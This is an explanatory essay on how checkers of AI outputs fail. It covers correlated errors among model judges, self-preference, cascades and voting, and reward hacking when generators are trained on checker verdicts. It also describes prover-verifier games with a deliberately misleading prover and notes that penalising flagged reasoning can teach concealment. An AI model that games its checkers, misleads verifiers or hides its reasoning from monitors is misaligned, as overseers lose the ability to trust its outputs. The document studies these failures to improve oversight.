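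Running 33 checkers on 100 answers means up to 3,300 checks per question. To reduce this, the researchers trained a checker with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by 99.97%. They trained it separately for each task on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so it may do worse on unfamiliar questions. Because it learned only from Weaver's scores, it also has little chance of catching errors that the larger checkers all miss.

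A firm with a single checking model can still hold a vote, because a model that works partly at random may give different verdicts on the same output. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), have n copies of a checker vote and accept the output if at least k approve. Otherwise the generator tries again. If each copy approves a bad output with probability q, independently of the others, the output passes with probability

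Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n copies.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without a check, the model ended up wrong 62% of the time. With six checkers voting on each answer, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, and each cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked answer. In another test, a customer-service bot revealed a password 22% of the time, and voting reduced this to 3.2%. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions match its formula only if the threshold is three.

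The formula underestimates the failure rate because it assumes that the checker is equally likely to approve every bad output. Suppose the copies approve 20% of bad outputs on average. If each bad output has a 20% chance of approval in each vote, about 10% get at least three votes out of six, and fewer than one in 10,000 get all six. But if the copies always approve one bad output in five and never approve the other four, 20% pass regardless of the threshold and the number of voters. Watts and Sokol therefore recommend estimating a separate approval rate for each output in a sample. For the password test, the simple formula predicted a failure rate of 2.2% and their method predicted 4.2%. The true rate was between the two.

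The paper also proves that enough votes can make failures as rare as one likes, if some good output is more likely to win approval than any bad one. It estimates by extrapolation that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the first test and 160 times as much in the second. But the samples contained only 100 and 50 outputs. If one output in a thousand is a bad one that the checker always approves, samples of that size will probably miss it, and no amount of voting will remove it. The paper acknowledges that nobody can fully guarantee that a good output will be the most likely to win approval.

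### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of all errors. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share of errors that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 40% of errors, the share of errors that both miss is 16% when their misses are independent, 28% at a correlation of 0.5, and 40% at a correlation of 1. The chance that the second checker misses an error the first has missed is then 40%, 70%, or 100%, respectively.

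The next table applies this to the running example, with 800 right answers, 200 wrong ones, and two checkers that each have a keep rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.6. The system accepts an answer only if both checkers accept it. The checkers' mistaken rejections have the same correlation as their misses.

| Correlation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
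| 0 | 32 | 648 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 684 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Adding more checkers may not solve the problem. Suppose all checkers give the same verdict on half of the errors and judge independently on the other half, and each checker misses 40% of the errors in both halves. The verdicts of any two checkers then have a correlation of 0.5. With ten checkers, 20% of the errors would still get past all of them, compared with about one in 10,000 if the checkers were fully independent.

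### How alike the errors of different models are

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models had got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. It used the published answers of 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm and 349 models on one run by Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

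Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

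Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a different measure, which compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to each option. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

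The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern, and the researchers couldn't establish its cause.

Both studies probably overstate how much models share real failings. People who write multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, and two unrelated models could easily both choose it. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the trend with accuracy, since they account for a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors. Neither problem readily explains why models from the same company agree more than other models of similar accuracy.

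Both studies also measured how models answer questions, not how they check answers. The two are connected because Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A checker that makes the same mistake as the generator will then accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues simulated this by having one model act as judge, using its answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

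Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So a firm that avoids using a model to check itself may still get biased judgments from a similar model made by another company.

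### Judges that prefer their own answers

The most extreme case of similarity is a model that judges its own work. In one set of comparisons in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 preferred its own news summaries 88% of the time and the other summaries 3% of the time, and the remaining results were ambiguous. Without an objective standard, it is hard to rule out that GPT-4's summaries were better.

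In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could establish which answer was right. Much of the self-preference was justified. On competition problems where the judge had written one of two answers and exactly one was right, Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was correct 97% of the time when it preferred that answer.

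But when its own answer was wrong and the other one was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models were generally more likely to do this. The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. The second matters more for a checker, though, because a check is meant to catch the generator's failures. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first.

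A model may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't judge a question that it couldn't answer, rather than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer just as often, authorship doesn't explain its preference. On average, preference unrelated to authorship accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance.

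Some of the bias remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own inferior answers 38% of the time, but only 5 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' inferior answers. The larger Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own inferior answers 22% of the time, 12 points more often than it preferred other models'.

This shows that many models don't favour their own answers, but a judge that is fooled equally by its own wrong answers and by other models' still misses those errors. The comparison also removes the effect of any mistake the judge shares with the other model, because the judge will find both answers equally convincing.

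Newer results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymous review is a poor safeguard. The judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, though that calculation included their own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency among frontier judges to favour their own families, but this was a side check that compared failure rates under different judges and could easily have missed a modest bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons between families can fail to separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

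### A different kind of checker that makes the same errors

If similar models miss the same errors, the natural remedy is to use a checker that works differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. These were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which has 27 billion parameters. They compared each with three fast, low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that explained their verdicts. All five models judged the same 5,003 cases, each consisting of a text and one criterion. Human raters had already judged the texts, which included chemistry answers, health advice, essays by language learners and chatbot dialogues.

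The decision models were much cheaper than the language models. Jev judged everything for about six cents, while the language models cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much. Across both decision models and two ways of running the judges, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons with the language models.

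Jev's confidence was also a fairly good guide to its accuracy on most of the material. Because Jev is also cheap to run, the researchers calculated how well a cascade would have done if it had kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the others to a language model. No cascade that started with Jev and used these language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the human labels, which favors the cascade. Majority-style votes among the judges were never significantly better than the most accurate judge taking part.

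The reason is that the judges made the same errors. Seven of the nine sets of cases used graded scales, such as a mark from 1 to 5. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven sets, 84 in total, and looked at the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 repeated Jev's wrong answer.

| Decision model | Verdicts that repeat its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent | Largest gain from a cascade |
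|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% | 2.7 points |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% | 1.7 points |

The expected figures are high because the judges tend to share biases, such as giving lower marks than people do. To account for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each language model gave the same wrong verdict on other cases with the same criterion and the same human label.

A cascade can beat its expensive checker only on cases where the cheap checker is confident and right and the expensive one would have been wrong. For Jev, the best cascade on each graded set had at most 14 such cases. Another reason the Decider gained little is that it was already the most accurate single judge on six of the nine sets. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* found larger gains because its expensive check was right by definition, so every case the cascade passed to it got the right verdict.

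More expensive language models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. No cascade that used them as the second stage beat the best single judge of either price level by more than 1.7 points. The researchers did not test the companies' strongest models.

The 96% figure probably overstates how often the judges were actually wrong. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges may also not have known conventions that the raters knew. For instance, the raters put 36% of the essay marks in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most about 4% there. In such cases the models may share a reasonable reading of the criterion that differs from the raters'. The most confident errors are also an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors on the graded sets, repetition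 exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 points on six sets and by 9 on the essays.

Even so, the judges also repeated each other's errors on cases where the raters had been unanimous, and on yes-or-no judgements of health advice. For those, the language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%. Something other than disputed labels must be involved, possibly training data. A model closely related to the OpenAI judge labelled part of the Decider's training data, and nobody outside the companies knows what the other models were trained on.

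A cascade saves money but adds little accuracy. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language-model judge at less than half the cost.

### Choosing the second checker

A firm that wants to catch more errors should care less about how good the second checker is overall than about how it does on the errors that the first one misses. If the checkers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that both miss is

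m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

Suppose a firm's current checker misses 40% of errors and the firm can add one of two others. A stronger model from the same family misses 30%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.7 with the current checker's. A weaker model from another family misses 50%, with a correlation of 0.1. If the firm adds the stronger model, both checkers miss about 28% of errors. If it adds the weaker one, both miss about 22%. The weaker model helps more because its misses overlap less with the current checker's, though the firm should also make sure that the weaker model doesn't reject too many right answers.

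Jev's results show that a different maker and a different design don't guarantee a low correlation, so the firm has to measure it. It can run each candidate checker on the wrong outputs that the current checker accepted, using outputs that people have labelled. This takes a fairly large sample. If 200 of the labelled outputs are wrong and the current checker misses 40% of them, only 80 remain for the comparison, and a candidate that catches half of those could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 61%.

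Giving a checker different information may help more than using a different model. OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as its code generator, so the two could easily make the same mistake about what a function does. But the reviewer can run the code, and a failed run is evidence of the mistake regardless of which model reads the result.

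## When the generator is trained on the checker's verdicts

A checker's catch rate, measured on labelled outputs, applies to the generator that wrote them. If developers then reward that generator for outputs the checker accepts, its outputs change and the measured rate is no longer accurate. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same reward as a right one.

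*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple task in which a model has to replace every digit of a number according to a rule. The checker tests only the last pair, so an answer that gets that pair right and everything else wrong receives full reward.

### How errors can rise along with the acceptance rate

Suppose the generator in the running example always answers the same 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and always fails the other 200. It makes two kinds of errors, one that the checker always catches and one that it always misses. At the start, 60% of its errors are the kind the checker catches. On the 200 questions it fails, the generator can earn a reward only by making errors the checker misses, so training pushes it toward those errors. On the other 800, it learns a style that the checker rejects less often.

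| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 720 | 80 | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Middle | 740 | 140 | 88% | 30% | 15.9% |
| End | 760 | 180 | 94% | 10% | 19.1% |

The generator is still right 80% of the time, but the acceptance rate has risen 14 points and the residual error has nearly doubled.

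Training on the same verdicts can also improve accuracy. Suppose instead that the generator has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and that training makes every kind of accepted answer four times as likely relative to the rejected kinds. The acceptance rate again reaches 94%. This time accuracy rises from 80% to 87% and the residual error stays at 10%, though the catch rate still falls, from 60% to 27%. A developer can't tell from the acceptance rate which of the two outcomes has occurred.

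A checker's blind spot matters only if the generator can find it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several deliberately weakened checkers and found that training exploited leniency toward things the model could do, such as padding its answers. When an exact checker supplied the reward, the same model's score on new test items rose from 0.731 to 0.871.

### Larger reward models hold out longer

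The classic measurements concern *reward models*, checkers trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human labels are expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then trained a generator to score well with each smaller model and tracked the score the large model gave the generator's answers, which they treated as the true score.

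The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

true score = d(α − β ln d),

where d measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so even a modest drop in β matters a lot. With α at 1, for example, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to one of 20, and raises the best true score from 1.4 to 5.0.

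The generator's size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes, and they used another model as a stand-in for the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and proposes a different formula, which explains 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments.

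### Language-model judges as rewards

General-purpose language models that were never trained as reward models now often do the scoring. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators on school mathematics problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and three judges from the same family, using a threshold that initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

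| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted | Catch rate | Generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 45% → 2% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 64% → 22% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 78% → 46% | 61% → 61% |

The middle judge accepted 90% of the final answers, but only 59% were right, so at least a third of the accepted answers were wrong. When Wang used the true answers as the reward in otherwise identical training, accuracy rose by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge caused the lack of progress. This explanation doesn't hold for a still smaller generator, which made no clear gain with the true answers either.

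The accepted errors looked ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the generator correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Across 12 pairings of judge and generator, the final severity of the problem correlated more strongly with the judge's initial skill at telling right answers from wrong ones (−0.69) than with the capability gap between the two models (−0.30), though 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. A judge's size didn't reliably indicate its skill, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had very different outcomes. The experiment covers one subject, small models and judges that answered without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5 also ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the numbers.

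Using judges that reason may change the form of the problem without solving it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that these judges are harder to exploit, but that generators trained on their verdicts scored well with a separate, stronger judge partly by writing outputs that misled it too.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used larger models and open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decided which criteria an answer met. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and again with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three frontier models not used in the training then reviewed the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all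 three reviewers rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions under the weak judge, so here too the judge mattered more than the generator's size.

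Testing the judges before training would have understated the difference between them. On the untrained generator's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as GPT-OSS-120B and less than four times as many scientific ones. During training it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, although the definition of an error was slightly stricter there. Both judges made nearly the same kinds of mistake. Often a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only one.

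Some exploits are much cruder. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a generator learned to append a different problem to its answer. The checker graded that problem instead and gave perfect scores, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the generator split simple operations into many trivial ones. After repeated corrections, the paper's final method still took its rewards from a checker, and it did better on competition mathematics than training on the true answers.

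### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train the checker against a generator that is trying to mislead it, and reward the generator for work that a weak checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with two models from the GPT-4 family. The generator, or prover, had used about a thousand times as much computation in its initial training as the checker, or verifier. Each round of the game went as follows:

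1. The prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, learning to score the right ones higher.
3. The prover trains on other problems in one of two roles, which the program assigns at random. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
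4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state.

In the version that worked best, a solution that scored below the average for its batch received a reward of −1 in either role. A solution that scored above the average received a reward equal in size to the difference. This reward was positive if the solution was right or wrong as its role required, and negative otherwise. The helpful prover was therefore penalized most for wrong solutions that scored highly.

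A trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next, because the verifier had by then trained on examples of it. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors. A verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover made training unstable, and one of equal size didn't become more robust. The researchers suspected that the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier so much like itself, though they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

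People also found the helpful prover's work easier to check, although no human judgement had gone into the rewards. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was right, and collected almost 16,000 judgements after dropping four people who did no better than chance. Accuracy and speed both improved over the rounds of training. By the end, the trained prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. Training only for right answers had the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the resulting solutions as on less optimised ones.

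The drawback was that the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracy as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training. The sneaky prover's errors also seemed to become harder for people to spot. That result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it, and the paper calls the pilot potentially flawed.

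Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model might solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for checking. Kim and Lee built such a system with much smaller models. Their rewriting model has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Splitting the work between two models therefore nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The 22.3% figure also isn't a fair measure of the original method, because their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the loss.

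Penalising a model when a monitor flags its reasoning can teach it to conceal that reasoning, which is another reason to leave the solver's own reasoning alone.

### Retraining the checker

The prover-verifier game keeps the checker up to date by retraining it on the generator's latest errors. Developers can do this in ordinary reinforcement learning too. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers divide the same total distance d into n equal stages and retrain the reward model for each, the final true score rises by

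βd ln n.

Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, but each stage needs a new set of labels. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after every retraining, which the researchers didn't test.

*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model during training and reports that this counters reward hacking, but the method relies on other language models to help with the updates, and those models also make errors. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a loop that can arise when the generator and checker are trained together, in which the generator writes empty answers and the checker earns high rewards for correctly marking them wrong. The remedy was to train the checker only on pairs that include at least one right answer, which again requires knowing which answers are right. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that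 operate computer screens, describes a system that retrains its judge on the current agent's behaviour, but still lists robustness under long training as an open problem.

The labels take almost no work to get for school mathematics and for programming tasks with good tests. For medical advice or literature reviews, experts have to write new labels at every stage, and the catch rate has to be measured again each time.

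### Keeping a checker out of training

The other remedy is to keep one checker's verdicts out of the rewards and use them only to measure progress. The three reviewers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues were used this way, and without them GPT-4o-mini's rising scores would have looked like steady improvement. But having three frontier models review every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. If the held-out checker is also the best one available, the developer gives up the benefit of training on its verdicts, which was considerable in that study.

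Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning signal that needs no checker. They have the generator write answers with access to the rubric, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reviewers' scores.

A held-out checker may share the training checker's blind spots. Wang showed a Llama model wrong answers that had fooled judges from the Qwen family. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama model, but those that had fooled the two stronger judges sometimes did. Agreement between two held-out judges is also limited evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of reward hacking by agents, two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs, but their shared verdict matched a human label in only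 18 of 23 cases. Those cases weren't a random sample, so the true rate of agreement with human labels could be quite different.

The measure must also be independent of the instructions the training checker followed. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge, reviewers with the rubric preferred the trained generator, while reviewers without it preferred the original. The trained generator's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate and less concise, and a reviewer following the same list has little reason to notice those faults.

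Developers can also make a held-out checker less reliable by using its scores too often to choose between models. Gao and colleagues, like Cobbe and colleagues, found that picking the highest-scoring of too many answers gives worse results, even without further training. A team that trains 20 versions of a generator and releases the one with the best held-out score is selecting in the same way, though this selection is far weaker than that from thousands of training steps.

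Having people label a small random sample of accepted outputs guards against both problems. In the worked example, 200 accepted answers would contain about 20 errors before training and 38 after, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

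## The regress argument, premise by premise

A labelled sample shows how often a checker goes wrong, but the people who write the labels make mistakes too. Someone could check the labels, and someone else could check that person's work. Followed to its end, this thought becomes an argument against relying on anything:

1. Nobody should rely on an output unless something reliable has checked it.
2. A checker's verdict is itself an output.
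3. So nobody should rely on a verdict unless a further reliable checker has checked it, and the same goes for that checker's verdict, and so on.
4. Nobody can complete an endless chain of checks, so nobody should rely on any output at all.

The conclusion can't be right, since people rely on checked work every day, usually with good results. It still matters which step fails, because each reply to the argument corresponds to something developers do. They tolerate some error, add more checkers, let checkers check each other, or review the verdicts instead of the answers.

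About 1,900 years ago, the Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. He was mocking the advice to lock up an unfaithful wife, who he said would seduce the guards first. The ancient Greek sceptics had a more general version. Anyone who defends a claim has to give a reason, and then a reason for that reason. The reasons either go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at one that has no support. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after the sceptic usually credited with it.

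Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, applied the regress to mathematical proofs, software and AI. A verifier cannot end the regress by checking itself, because an error in it may make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe. The paper also says that further checking keeps raising the probability that a result is correct, and that probabilistic methods should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The first conclusion is about certainty, but a firm deciding whether to use a model's answers needs only enough assurance for its purpose. The claim about probability is therefore the one that matters to the firm, though it holds only under a condition.

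### Reliance without certainty

The first premise is too strong. In the earlier cost example, using the cheap model's answers unchecked was the best choice whenever a wrong answer cost less than about 50 times the price of a cheap answer. A more careful premise would be that nobody should rely on an output without good reason to think the error rate is low enough for the purpose.

The regress then returns in a milder form, because the reason for trusting a checker is usually a measurement, and the measurement may be wrong. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that every judgement about our own reliability is also fallible, so each further judgement reduces the original probability until nothing remains.

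Whether this happens depends on how a verdict behaves when the check above it fails. Suppose that a verdict is right 95% of the time if the check above it is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't. If p₁ is the chance that the check above is sound, then the chance that the verdict is right is

p₀ = 0.5 + 0.45p₁.

The same formula gives p₁ from the check above that, and so on up the chain. The table shows how much the top of the chain matters.

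| Links in the chain | Verdict is right, if the top check is unsound | Verdict is right, if the top check is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| Endless | 90.9% | 90.9% |

After five links, whether the top check is sound changes the result by less than two percentage points. Even an endless chain gives a definite answer, about 91%. The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg, who have worked out the mathematics of such chains, call this effect "fading foundations". Hume's fear comes true only in the special case where a verdict is never right unless the check above it is sound. The formula is then p₀ = 0.95p₁, and confidence falls below 50% after 14 links.

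So the fourth step doesn't follow, because a chain that nobody could complete can still support a fair degree of confidence. But the calculation started from two figures about the checkers, 95% and 50%, and someone has to measure these because making the chain longer doesn't provide them.

### A further check of the same output

"Checking the checker" can mean two different things. A second model can judge the same output afresh, with the system accepting the output only if both checkers approve. Or someone can audit the checker itself, by reviewing its reasons or testing it on cases where the right verdict is known.

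In the running example of 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, a second check helped less when the checkers' mistakes overlapped more. The next table adds more checkers of the same quality. In its middle columns, all the checkers give the same verdict on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and judge the rest independently.

| Checkers | Accepted, independent | Residual error | Accepted, half shared | Residual error | Accepted, all shared | Residual error |
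|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 10% | 800 | 10% | 800 | 10% |
| 2 | 680 | 4.7% | 740 | 7.6% | 800 | 10% |
| 3 | 596 | 2.1% | 698 | 6.6% | 800 | 10% |
| 4 | 530 | 1.0% | 665 | 6.4% | 800 | 10% |
| 10 | 279 | under 0.01% | 539 | 7.4% | 800 | 10% |

If the checkers are independent, a firm can get as much assurance as it wants by adding more checks. Seven checks bring the residual error below 0.1%, but they also reject more than half of the right answers. An infinite chain would accept nothing, which is the regress argument's conclusion.

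When the checkers share half of their verdicts, the residual error falls until the fourth check and then rises. By that point, nearly all the remaining errors are ones that every checker misses, so later checks catch almost nothing and keep rejecting correct answers. An endless chain would accept 400 answers, 40 of them wrong, for a residual error of 10%. A single checker gives the same residual error but accepts twice as many answers. Language models share errors to a considerable degree, so this case is more realistic than the one with independent checkers.

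A firm can't tell from the number of rejections which case it is in. Suppose the checkers miss exactly the same wrong answers but mistakenly reject right ones independently. The number of accepted answers then falls from 800 to 728 with two checkers and 663 with three, so the checking looks more rigorous, but the residual error rises from 10% to 11% and then 12.1%.

### Checkers that watch each other

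In his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", the economist Leonid Hurwicz considered how a society can enforce its rules when the enforcers may break them. If every guardian needs a superior, the line of guardians never ends. But a limited number of guardians can watch one another, which is the circle in the trilemma.

A circle of checkers can work well against corruption. A guard who takes bribes knows what he ought to be doing, and the risk that a colleague will report him is a reason to do it. That risk doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because a checker that can't detect a gap in a proof will still miss it when another checker is watching. Developers can penalise a checker for bad verdicts during training, but only if they know which verdicts were bad.

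Mutual checking does produce some information. The Weaver system showed that agreement rates among three independent checkers can reveal how accurate each one is, but only if they do better than chance. In the earlier example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement rates as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. A few dozen labelled answers would be enough to tell which set is correct, which comparing the checkers with each other cannot do.

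Another economist, David Rahman, proposed a different solution in "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012). The employer audits the monitor, without needing a second one, by occasionally asking a worker in secret to slack off and paying the monitor for reporting it. The employer knows the right answer in those cases, so the monitor can't earn the money by reporting that all is well.

### Reviewing the reasons for a verdict

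An auditor can also judge whether the checker's reasons for individual verdicts are sound. The hope is that this is easier than checking the answer itself, so that each step up the chain needs less ability than the one below.

It is reasonable to hope that a checker's rejection will be easier to verify than the work it checked. If the checker flags a division by zero on line 12 of a proof, the reviewer only has to look at that line. A report of no errors doesn't point to any line, so the reviewer has to go through the whole proof again.

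In the first experiments, the reviewers were people. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models also seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out. Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticised code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In both projects, the regress stopped after one step because a person decided whether the critique was right.

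Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, gave this job to a model. Their checker reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score s′ of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs. If their score is s, the checker's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|.

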